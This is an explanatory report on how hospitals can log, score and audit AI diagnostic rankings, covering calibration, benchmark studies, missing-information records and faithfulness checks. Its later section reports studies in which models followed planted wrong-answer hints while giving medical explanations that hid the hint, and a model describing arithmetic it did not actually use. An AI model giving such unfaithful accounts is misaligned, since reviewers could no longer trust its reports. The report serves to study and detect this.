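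A diagnostic log's main record should rank hypotheses by probability. A hospital can check probabilities against what its patients turned out to have, but no outcome can show whether a danger weight of 100 was correct. A reader can also use the probabilities and weights to rebuild the ranking by danger, but can't recover the probabilities from the danger ranking alone.

If the clinician's screen listed diagnoses by danger, the log should keep both that order and the order by likelihood. Otherwise a review panel might conclude that the system ranked embolism as the most likely diagnosis and that the doctor ignored it. The log would also need the weights, their version and the name of whoever approved them. Experiments with clinicians can test how either kind of list affects the doctor's own diagnosis.

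### Scoring a ranking against the truth

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. If a scan shows that the woman has a pulmonary embolism, which was third by probability, her case counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3. It would be a hit for both on the list ordered by danger, so a hospital should never mix the two kinds of list in one statistic. "Other" should not count as a hit, even when the correct diagnosis was not one of those named.

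Top-k accuracy ignores the probabilities. The Brier score uses them. For each entry, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if that diagnosis was correct or 0 if it was not, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

(0.60 − 0)² + (0.25 − 0)² + (0.10 − 1)² + (0.05 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.81 + 0.0025 = 1.235

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Giving all four entries 0.25 would have scored 0.75, so the system did worse here than a uniform guess. The list could still be good. If its probabilities are right, then among 100 similar patients, 60 have a strain, 25 have pneumonia, 10 have an embolism and 5 have something else, and the average score is 0.565, which is better than the uniform guess. One missed embolism is therefore weak evidence about the system, though it is a good reason to review the case.

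Researchers define the Brier score in more than one way, so a published score is hard to interpret without its formula. Some divide the total by the number of entries, which gives 0.31 for this case. Others score only the leading diagnosis, which gives 0.60², or 0.36.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated diagnoses prove correct. About one in ten of the diagnoses that a calibrated system puts at 0.10 is correct. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* points out that a model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for instance by giving a probability of 0.70 to a group in which only 30% have the disease. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency within each band of predictions,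 averaged across the bands.

The Brier score only partly reflects calibration, so models with similar scores can differ widely in how well calibrated they are. In the study of blistering diseases, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had Brier scores of 0.104 and 0.109 for their leading diagnosis, but calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.08. A hospital that wanted to show probabilities to doctors would therefore have a good reason to prefer Gemini's.

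Checking calibration requires many patients and reliable records of what they turned out to have. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, 100 patients given an embolism probability of 0.10 could easily include from 4 to 16 with clots by chance. If a doctor sends a patient home with a diagnosis of muscle strain and another hospital finds a clot, the first hospital's log may count the strain as correct. The system would then look better calibrated than it is, and the error would mostly affect dangerous diseases that nobody tested for.

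### An 80% failure rate

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went in stages from the differential diagnosis through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. The models answered in free text, and medical students matched the answers to the manual's multiple-choice options. The failure rate for the differential often exceeded 80%, and HealthDay (2026) reports that it did so in every model. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, announced that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

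Putting those two figures side by side exaggerates the gap, because they come from different scoring rules. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The 90% figure is close to the accuracy that the models achieved with partial credit. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, sets out the results under both rules:

| Scoring rule | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
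|---|---|---|
| Every option right | Under 20% correct | Over 60% correct |
| Partial credit | About 75% correct | About 85–95% correct |

The strict rule fails a list for any mismatch with the answer key. Suppose the key for the woman with chest pain contained muscle strain, pneumonia, embolism and pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. The list in the table above would fail because it lacks pericarditis, even though it includes the disease she had. A list with all four would also fail if it added heartburn. A model that judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently, would get all six right only 18% of the time. The difference of 10–20 percentage points under partial credit is therefore a better guide to how much weaker the models were at differential diagnosis.

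Rao and colleagues conclude that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rate alone can't establish this, because a list can fail for being too long as well as too short. They left optional reasoning settings off and blocked web search to test the basic models, which probably lowered the scores. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised the scores. Only one student scored each answer, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García notes that scoring by students adds some subjectivity.

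The study provides evidence about which diseases a model puts on its list, but it did not include doctors for comparison or score the order of the diagnoses. A hospital could use a similar answer key to check a sample of logged lists for omissions.

### Real emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science*. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, at three points in each patient's care. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from o1, scored them on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A list scores 4 or 5 if it contains the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

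| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' findings because the two studies scored the lists differently. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list contained the patient's actual disease, which is in effect top-5 accuracy. Rao and colleagues checked whether it contained every reasonable disease and no others. The list for the woman with chest pain passes the first test but could fail the second.

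A test that only checks whether the right diagnosis is on the list can reward long lists. The blogger allenlimd makes this criticism in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, citing 101 published cases in which o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, ranked the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. The objection is strong for tests that don't limit the list's length, but weaker for the emergency cases, where the doctors and the model had the same limit of five diagnoses. The 67.1% is the share of cases in which o1 listed the right diagnosis at any rank, but the post treats it as the share in which o1 ranked it first.

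Reported diagnostic accuracy can depend as much on the measure as on the model, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the resulting figures. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52%, included it anywhere in its list in 78.3%, and gave a correct, very close or helpful diagnosis in 97.9%.

The emergency study is still the better evidence of how these models handle real records. But it used only text, the raters gave the same score 54% of the time, and no one used the lists to treat patients. The lists were also produced for research, so the study doesn't show whether a stored ranking helps a later reviewer.

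### Rubrics for the whole differential

A list that includes the right disease may still omit a dangerous one or give reasons that do not fit the patient. Brodeur and colleagues checked for dangerous omissions in a set of teaching cases by measuring what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list contained at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. This measure deserves more attention than top-1 accuracy when a hospital keeps the log partly for safety.

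They also used Revised-IDEA, a ten-point scale that grades written reasoning on the case summary, the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the justification for the alternatives. o1-preview received full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. When nearly every answer gets full marks, the scale can't be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. It also grades how well the reasoning reads and doesn't test whether that reasoning produced the ranking.

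Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, score the differential separately from factual grounding, coherence, management and safety. They use a language model as the grader, calibrated against physicians' ratings on 110 cases. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest of the eight systems on every component. A hospital could use the same approach to grade thousands of logged differentials, provided its own physicians regularly checked a sample of the grades.

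### Results with newer models

The best models have become better at naming the final diagnosis. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right one in 90.7% of cases, against 74.2% for GPT-4.1. To pass the benchmark's strict test, a model must also complete all the required clinical actions and ask every essential question. The two Claude models passed in 29.4% and 28.8% of cases, and failed the others mostly because they left out actions. Rao's study found a similar pattern, in which models scored high on the final diagnosis and low on a complete work-up. But the strict test does not score the differential, so it can't show whether newer models would still fail 80% of Rao's questions.

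Models from late 2025 still performed poorly on difficult cases with images. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5 with a medium reasoning setting scored 0.48 out of 1 in neurology, 0.31 in radiology and 0.21 in nephrology. A hospital should check accuracy and calibration for each specialty, because an average over all departments could hide poor performance in one of them.

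Some wrong diagnoses occur because the model commits to an answer before it has enough evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence* (2026) took cases in which this had happened and gave the models the evidence they had not waited for. The correct diagnosis then moved to first place in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model. A log that held only the final ranking would make such errors look like poor medical knowledge. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test in psychiatry, found that the models with the highest diagnostic accuracy still often committed to an answer when they should have asked for more information.

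## Recording missing information

A model that commits to a diagnosis too early can still produce a ranking that looks complete. To find out what was wrong with the ranking, a reviewer needs a record of which facts were missing at the time and why.

### Six kinds of gap

How someone could have obtained a missing fact depends on why it is missing. The table illustrates six kinds of missing information using the case of the 45-year-old woman with chest pain, whose probability of pulmonary embolism was 0.10. The details are again fictional.

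| Kind of gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | Whether she takes a contraceptive pill | A question |
| Not examined | Whether pressing on her chest hurts | A brief examination |
| Test not done | A blood test for clots | A blood sample |
| Result pending | The chest X-ray, taken but not yet reported | Waiting |
| Result out of date | Oxygen level, last measured five hours ago | A new measurement |
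| Sources in conflict | She says she has never had a clot, but a letter from another hospital mentions one | A call to the other hospital |

Software that checks only for empty fields will miss conflicts and out-of-date results, like those that misled BEACON in Bern, because those fields are filled in.

Pending results need their own label so that a reviewer doesn't blame anyone for lacking a result that did not exist yet. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), 32 language models worked through 20 complex cases of blood cancer by requesting one item of information at a time. Of their requests, 15.2% were for items that were not yet available.

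The log also needs a way to record that someone asked a question and the patient didn't know the answer. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that asks follow-up questions and adds the answers to its description of the patient, but leaves out answers such as "I am not sure". Anyone who read only that description could not tell whether the agent had asked about a missing detail.

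### Why "not recorded" must not become "absent"

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a 41-year-old woman tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, and the software doesn't check for this. Such a sudden headache can be a sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). When prompted, the software names the haemorrhage as a possibility, but it advises against a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord) and recommends routine follow-up.

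Some invented figures show what happens if the log stores the unasked question as a "no". Suppose that 5% of patients with her history have a haemorrhage, and that the headache began suddenly in 95% of those who have one and 20% of those who don't. The probability of haemorrhage then depends on what the log holds:

| Sudden onset | Probability of haemorrhage |
|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 |
| Not asked | 0.05 |
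| Absent | 0.003 |

Storing "absent" makes the haemorrhage appear 15 times less likely, even though nobody asked the question. It also misleads the review panel, because the record would seem to justify sending her home. The log should therefore allow at least three values for every finding (present, absent and unknown) and record what kind of gap each unknown is.

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested how models handle incomplete histories. They generated conversations between a doctor and patients with headache or facial pain, spread evenly across 33 diagnoses. The full script covered 40 features of the illness, but in the shortest conversations the doctor asked about only eight. With the full script, 97.5% of GPT-5.2's lists of possible diagnoses included the right one. The researchers also asked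 it whether each patient needed a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, and allowed it to answer that it was inappropriate to decide. It gave that answer 5.2% of the time with complete histories and 13.8% with a fifth of the information. Its lists stayed at just over five diagnoses.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite the rise from 5.2% to 13.8% as a sign that the model barely recognises when it can't yet decide. That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because declining to decide is only one sensible response to an incomplete history. A doctor might instead order a CT scan because so much is unknown. The results for urgency are harder to justify. Among patients with dangerous conditions such as meningitis, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 7.0% when the history was complete and for 42.9% when it was a fifth complete. The model was less cautious when it had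 less information, as one would expect if it treated unasked questions as negative answers.

The result for lumbar puncture is more dramatic but less certain. Auger and Scott looked at patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage who would typically need a lumbar puncture. When the history was 40% complete or less, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini always advised against the test, even when the haemorrhage was on their lists of possible diagnoses. But the published percentages suggest that there were only about 16 such patients across all levels of completeness, so this finding may be based on two or three people. The patients were also simulated, and each had only one condition.

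### Which gaps can change the next action

Almost everything about a patient is unknown, so a log can't list every missing fact. A missing fact is worth listing if learning it could change what the clinician does next. To work this out, the software needs the current probability of the disease, the accuracy of the test that would supply the fact, and the probability at which the clinician would act differently.

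For the woman with chest pain, the missing blood test has a sensitivity of 0.95, which means that it is positive in 95% of people who have a clot. Its specificity is 0.40, which means that it is negative in 40% of people who don't. Among 1,000 patients like her, the results would be:

| Result | Clot | No clot | Total | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 540 | 635 | 0.15 |
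| Negative | 5 | 360 | 365 | 0.014 |
| Before the test | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

A positive result would barely change the probability of a clot, while a negative one would make a clot about seven times less likely. That difference matters only if it could change whether the doctor orders a CT scan of the chest. Missing an embolism had a harm weight of 100 in the earlier example. If the scan has a weight of 2, for the radiation, the injected dye and the expense, scanning is worthwhile above a probability of 0.02, where the expected harm of not scanning (100 × 0.02) equals the harm of the scan. The woman's probability is above that threshold now and would stay there after a positive result, but it would fall below the threshold after a negative one. The blood test could therefore spare her the scan, so it belongs on the list.

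Pressing on her chest could not change the doctor's decision to order the scan. If pressing hurts in 20% of patients with an embolism and 40% of those without, pain would lower her probability of embolism to 0.05 and no pain would raise it to 0.13. Both are above the 0.02 threshold for ordering the scan.

The value of information is the harm someone can expect to avoid by getting it before acting. Scanning all 1,000 patients causes 2,000 units of harm. Testing their blood first leads to 635 scans (1,270 units) and five missed clots (500 units), a total of 1,770. The test is therefore worth 230 units, or 0.23 per patient, minus any harm the test itself causes. Pressing on the chest is worth nothing for this decision, although it might help with another, such as whether to treat a muscle strain.

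Developers often use a simpler measure, expected information gain, which is the average fall in uncertainty about the diagnosis:

EIG(q) = H(D) − Σₐ P(a) × H(D | a), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here q is the question or test, D is the list of diagnoses, and a is each possible answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If the only question is whether the woman has a clot, entropy starts at 0.469 bits. It would fall to 0.104 after a negative blood test and rise to 0.609 after a positive one. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.425, so the expected gain from the blood test is 0.044 bits. The expected gain from pressing on the chest is 0.012 bits, even though the answer could not affect the scan.

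The formula does not account for harm or cost. The blood test would score the same 0.044 bits if it were distinguishing between two harmless viruses with the same probabilities. A CT scan that is almost always right would rank far above the blood test, at nearly 0.469 bits, because the formula has no term for radiation or expense. A log can sort its gaps by expected information gain, but the top gap may not be the most urgent.

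### Whether the missing value can cross the threshold

Some decisions allow a simpler check that needs no probabilities. Clinicians use scoring systems that give points for each finding and recommend an action once the total reaches a threshold. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, used 16 of these systems to test whether language models can tell when a missing value matters. They calculated the lowest and highest totals that the patient could have, given what was known:

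- If the lowest possible total is at or above the threshold, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing values are.
- If the highest possible total is below the threshold, the patient can't meet it.
- If the threshold lies between them, nobody can decide without more information.

The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). A previous stroke counts for two points, while heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count for one each. A total of two or more means high risk. A 65-year-old man who has had a stroke scores between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk even if the rest of his history is missing. If his stroke history is missing too, his total could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and the missing information could change his risk category.

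Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models 94 short cases and tested each model only on the scoring systems it had explained correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When values that could change the answer were missing, they often answered anyway. The correct response in these cases was that the answer could not be determined. GPT-5.2 gave that response only 11% of the time, or 57% when prompted to think step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 57% and 60% of the time, respectively.

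In 102 of the 125 errors in the step-by-step answers, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items. In one case, a man with acute pancreatitis had no points from the four known items of a severity score, and the other four were missing. The threshold for severe disease was three points, so his total could have been on either side of it. Gemini 3 Pro identified the four missing blood results, but rated enough of them as unlikely to be abnormal and classified the disease as not severe.

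Models also declined to answer when they had enough information. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined because one item of a newborn's Apgar score was missing, even though the other items already added up to seven, which counts as normal, and the missing item could not lower the total. A prompt that stressed the danger of mistakes made Llama 4 Maverick better at recognizing cases it couldn't decide (86%, up from 64%) but worse at deciding the ones it could (62%, down from 81%). The warning seems to have made the model more hesitant in general without making it better at identifying which gaps mattered.

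Ordinary software can do this check without a language model by adding up the lowest and highest possible totals and storing both in the log. It should test missing items together. If a patient has no CHADS₂ points and the notes don't cover blood pressure or diabetes, the two items together could bring the total to two, but a filter that tested them one at a time would discard both. Sivanathan and colleagues raise a similar problem: when no question is decisive by itself, a system that always asks the single most informative one can do worse than one that plans ahead.

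The check is less useful for open-ended diagnosis, which has no maximum score. It also treats a very unlikely value the same as a likely one. Gemini's guess about the pancreatitis was wrong under the benchmark's rules, but a doctor might reasonably make the same guess while waiting for the blood results. Logging the four results as normal would be the serious failing, because nobody could then see that Gemini had guessed.

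### Software that looks for its own gaps

Wong and colleagues' MedClarify chooses its questions using a version of expected information gain. It lists five diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes several questions whose answers could favour another listed diagnosis over the leading one, plus one question that looks for a disease not on the list. For each question, a language model produces one new list assuming the patient says yes and another assuming the patient says no. MedClarify asks the question with the best score, updates the probabilities, and repeats the process up to ten times.

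The score is also higher for questions whose two answers lead to very different groups of diseases, and for those that keep a wider range of diagnoses open. Its information-gain part weights "yes" and "no" at one half each, however likely they are. For the blood test above, this would give a gain of 0.112 bits instead of 0.044, because the negative result counts for more than it should. Equal weighting can also favour a question about a rare exposure, even though nearly every patient will answer no.

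The researchers tested MedClarify on 469 published cases, using a simulated patient who knew the full history. When they hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main symptom, MedClarify's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than that of a model that asked no questions. Its advantage over a system that asked questions but had no formula for choosing them was only 5.7 points, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The formula can still make a difference in individual cases. For a man with severe pain in the lower chest, the system without it asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and circulation, and settled on a heart condition. MedClarify asked about vomiting and alcohol and found pancreatitis.

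Wong and colleagues also measured how much a model's accuracy fell when they hid different kinds of information. It fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 points without imaging, and about 7 points each without symptoms or the physical examination. This is a reason to take particular care to record in the log which tests nobody has done, though the relative sizes of these drops probably depend on the kind of case. Wong and colleagues did not assess whether MedClarify's questions were safe or clinically appropriate.

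At every step, MedClarify writes several questions, scores them, and asks only one. The unasked questions would be useful in a diagnostic log because they list missing information, each with an estimate of how the ranking would change. But Wong and colleagues say that the confidence scores only have to put the diagnoses in a meaningful order. That is enough to choose a question, but a hospital that wants to know whether an answer could move a diagnosis across a probability threshold such as 0.02 needs calibrated probabilities.

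The MeDxAgent system (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to writing the list that a log needs. One component reports up to three general gaps, such as vital signs, and up to three facts that would help separate the leading diagnoses. Another component uses this report to choose the next question. For the first nine turns, the report contains only general gaps, because early guesses about the diagnosis can steer the conversation in the wrong direction. In a related test, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 34.7% when the system began asking questions aimed at its leading diagnoses at turn 2 instead of turn 10.

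Adding the gap report to a simpler version of the system lowered accuracy on 4,421 cases from 52.8% to 50.6%. Sanghvi and colleagues found that the system's questions became more likely to get answers, but they tended to draw out support for the leading diagnosis, so a wrong guess gathered more and more detail. In the full system, where simulated specialists also proposed other diagnoses, removing the report lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%. This is a reason to log general gaps as well as those that follow from the current ranking. The accuracy figures cover only the final diagnosis, so they don't measure whether the reported gaps were the right ones.

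### How often models answer anyway

Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from exam questions and showed that a model will still choose one of the wrong answers, but those questions left the patient's history intact. Their test of five models on 861 health questions from the HealthBench benchmark is more relevant to missing information. The models gave specific guidance too early in 73–96% of the questions that lacked important context and contained no obvious sign of danger. The rate was 5–36% for equally vague questions that suggested an emergency.

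The models were therefore much better at reacting to a visible warning sign than at noticing that one might be missing. This is a serious weakness in diagnosis, because the woman with the sudden headache seems low-risk until somebody asks how it began. A prompt encouraging caution lowered the overall rate of premature answers on HealthBench by only 4–8 percentage points. Other language models graded the answers and may have missed some finer clinical judgments.

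Braitsch and colleagues measured how much of the available information models obtained when they could request whatever they wanted. Each cancer case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they often didn't read genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), which may be partly because better models both request more and reason better. A model also scores higher on this measure if it requests everything, whether or not the results could change the treatment.

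The written reasoning gave little indication of what was missing. Braitsch and colleagues graded it on a ten-point scale adapted from the one Brodeur and colleagues used, and 91% of the reasoning traces scored six or more. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with exceptions such as GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 8.9 for reasoning but only 56.4% for accuracy. A hospital can't rely on reviewers to find the gaps by reading a fluent trace, so the software should record the missing items separately.

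### Long lists and needless tests

A doctor who sees twelve missing facts on the screen may feel obliged to find all twelve. Any tests this requires cost money and can raise false alarms that lead to more tests. The blood test for clots, for example, would be positive in 540 of the 900 patients without a clot. Sivanathan and colleagues worry mainly about software that reassures people too easily, but they accept that unnecessary referrals crowd emergency departments and set off further investigations. They also cite an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

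The usual proposal, to log only the gaps that could change the next action, works well only if the system's probabilities are right, and an overconfident system would log the fewest gaps. Suppose the software had wrongly put the probability of the woman's embolism at 0.01 instead of 0.10. A positive blood test would then raise it to only 0.016, still below the threshold for a scan. The filter would therefore remove the blood test from the list, and a review panel would find no record of the one gap that could have exposed the mistake.

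The better solution is to apply the filter to the display and keep the longer list in the log, with the reason for leaving each item off the screen. For the woman with chest pain, three entries might look like this:

| Missing fact | Kind of gap | Possible effect on the ranking | Effect on the next action | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for clots | Test not done | Embolism falls to 0.014 or rises to 0.15 | No scan if negative | Yes |
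| Pain when pressing on the chest | Not examined | Embolism falls to 0.05 or rises to 0.13 | None, scan either way | No |
| Chest X-ray | Result pending, due 11:30 | Pneumonia could move to first place | Antibiotics if it shows pneumonia | Yes |

The stored list still needs a limit, or it would fill up with facts irrelevant to the patient's complaint. A reasonable rule is to keep any missing fact that could reorder the leading diagnoses or affect a dangerous one, even if it would not change the next action. If the first probability estimate proves wrong, the monitoring team can rerun the filter with a better one.

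This arrangement answers most of the objection, because the treating clinician sees only the short list and spends less time reading it. Some pressure remains, because a doctor who knows that a review panel may later read the longer list could order tests just to keep it short. None of these studies measured how many tests practising doctors ordered after seeing a gap list, so we can't tell from them how strong either effect would be.

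## Testing whether the log shows what drove the diagnosis

A log can include the full ranking and list all the missing information but still give the wrong reason for a diagnosis. Suppose a system wrongly ranks pulmonary embolism last and gives a clear chest X-ray as its reason. If the X-ray did lower the probability, the developers should change how the system weighs X-rays. That change wouldn't help if the system had copied "muscle strain" from the triage note and cited the X-ray only afterwards. Faithfulness is how closely the recorded reasons match what drove the output.

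### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

A language model writes both its answer and its reasons by predicting text, so the reasons it gives may not be what led to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful reasoning trace. Reversing any step must change the answer, the answer must depend on the written steps and not on something else, the trace must include every important cause, and the logic must be sound. They apply the last condition less strictly, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

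Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal activity. Researchers who traced that activity found that the model relied partly on memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn to do at school.

The medical evidence comes mostly from exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of them to three commercial models and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell from 86–92% to 15–27%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. The other two models almost never did, so a reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.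 A model may treat such a line as an instruction, and real records rarely contain anything so blunt, but they do contain milder hints, such as a diagnosis copied from a referral letter.

Hint tests can make a trace look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. In several settings, the reasoning was incomplete because it never mentioned the hint, but it still influenced the answer. The omission is still serious for a review panel, because the missing cause may be the one that needs fixing.

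Many developers rely on the text anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning, and 14 of the 35 medical papers depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The medical sample is small and machine-classified, and it ends in June 2025. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) reviewed medical language models and found that most evaluations measured accuracy and few examined how a model reached its answer.

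Asking for reasons can also change the answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text, and 82 models scored lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The strongest models' scores fell least, so newer models may lose little or nothing. A hospital that asks for reasons to fill its log should still check whether the diagnoses change. A reviewer who asks the model months later why it chose a diagnosis will get new text from a new prompt, which is poor evidence about the original decision.

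### What a source citation establishes

A citation lets a reader check that a source exists and supports the claim, but not whether the claim affected the ranking. For the 45-year-old woman with chest pain, who had taken a long flight, a system might correctly cite a guideline that says long flights raise the risk of clots. The system could still have based its 0.10 for embolism entirely on her heart rate and given the same number without the flight. Bao and colleagues raise this objection to DeepRare, a system that links its reasoning about rare diseases to medical sources.

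Citing the patient's record is more useful because it identifies an input that a reviewer can remove. Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote the exact words of the case that it relied on. This allowed the steps to be tested for faithfulness, though it did not make them faithful.

### Five checks

The reviewer should first re-run the diagnosis from the stored state, with the same inputs, prompt and model version. If the output matches, the log holds enough to repeat the diagnosis, but the match doesn't show why the model made it. A large difference means that an input is missing, the vendor has changed the model, or the model's answers vary a lot. Small differences are normal. Jev, the commercial model that Decision2Care mainly uses, does not always give the same answer to the same request.

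The next check is to remove one finding and run the diagnosis again. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the words behind each reasoning step in turn, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), six models named the key clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Removing a named concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not.

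These low percentages do not prove that the other reasons were false. When several findings point to the same disease, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all, so Afolabi and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Both studies counted only changed answers, so they would miss a removal that cut a diagnosis's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 but left it ranked first.

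The way the reviewer removes a finding also affects what they learn. Deleting a blood result shows what the system would have done without the test, while replacing it with a normal value shows what it would have done if the test had been normal. An obvious gap in the text may itself affect the model, so the reviewer should try removing the finding in more than one way.

Reordering or rewording the options tests whether the output depends on presentation. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models examples in which the correct answer was always option B, and this had almost no effect on their later choices. Option order had misled older models much more easily. Bao and colleagues tried 14 variations in the order of options, the wording of questions and the format of the record, and Decision2Care's accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Bolla and colleagues reworded whole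 cases, and their models kept the same answer between 49% and 90% of the time. Average accuracy can stay stable while the answer for an individual patient changes, so the panel has to test the case under review. Even a stable answer may not be based on the right findings, because the system might rely on the same bad shortcut however the case is worded. If the system writes its own list instead of choosing from fixed options, the reviewer can reorder the notes.

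A removal test is hard to interpret without also repeating the unchanged run to measure how much the output varies by chance. In Bolla and colleagues' study, OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in 73% of repeated runs. If the removal runs used similar settings, roughly a quarter of its answers would have changed with nothing removed, which is close to the 28% that changed when a concept was removed.

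Chance variation also affects their most striking result, that removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The difference may also arise because wrong answers are less stable, while easy cases have several findings that support the same correct answer. Their formula can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't subtract changes that occur by chance.

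The last check is to compare the stated reasons with what changed the output. The invented results below are for the woman with chest pain. The system listed her heart rate and her flight as reasons to suspect an embolism.

| Removed from the input | Named as a reason? | Probability of embolism, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.10 (single runs 0.08–0.12) |
| Heart rate of 108 | Yes | 0.09 |
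| Long flight | Yes | 0.05 |
| Heart rate and long flight | Yes | 0.02 |
| Triage label "clot pathway" | No | 0.04 |

The flight clearly mattered. The heart rate seems irrelevant when removed alone, but removing it after the flight lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.02, an effect that testing one finding at a time would have missed. The triage label mattered at least as much as the flight, but the system's stated reasons omitted it, so they were relevant but incomplete. The comparison can't show how the model combined the findings or whether it should have used them.

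These checks are necessary however carefully someone reads the explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness by experiment, separately from grading the written reasoning. It also notes that Afolabi and colleagues' removal test was small and covered only multiple-choice answers, and that no equivalent exists yet for free-text differentials. Until one does, stated reasons are best used as a list of things to test.

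### Decision2Care

Bao and colleagues designed Decision2Care to make such tests quick. Its model answers two kinds of typed questions, which have a fixed form of answer. The model gives either a probability for each option in a list or a single probability that a statement is true, such as that a particular blood test should be ordered now.

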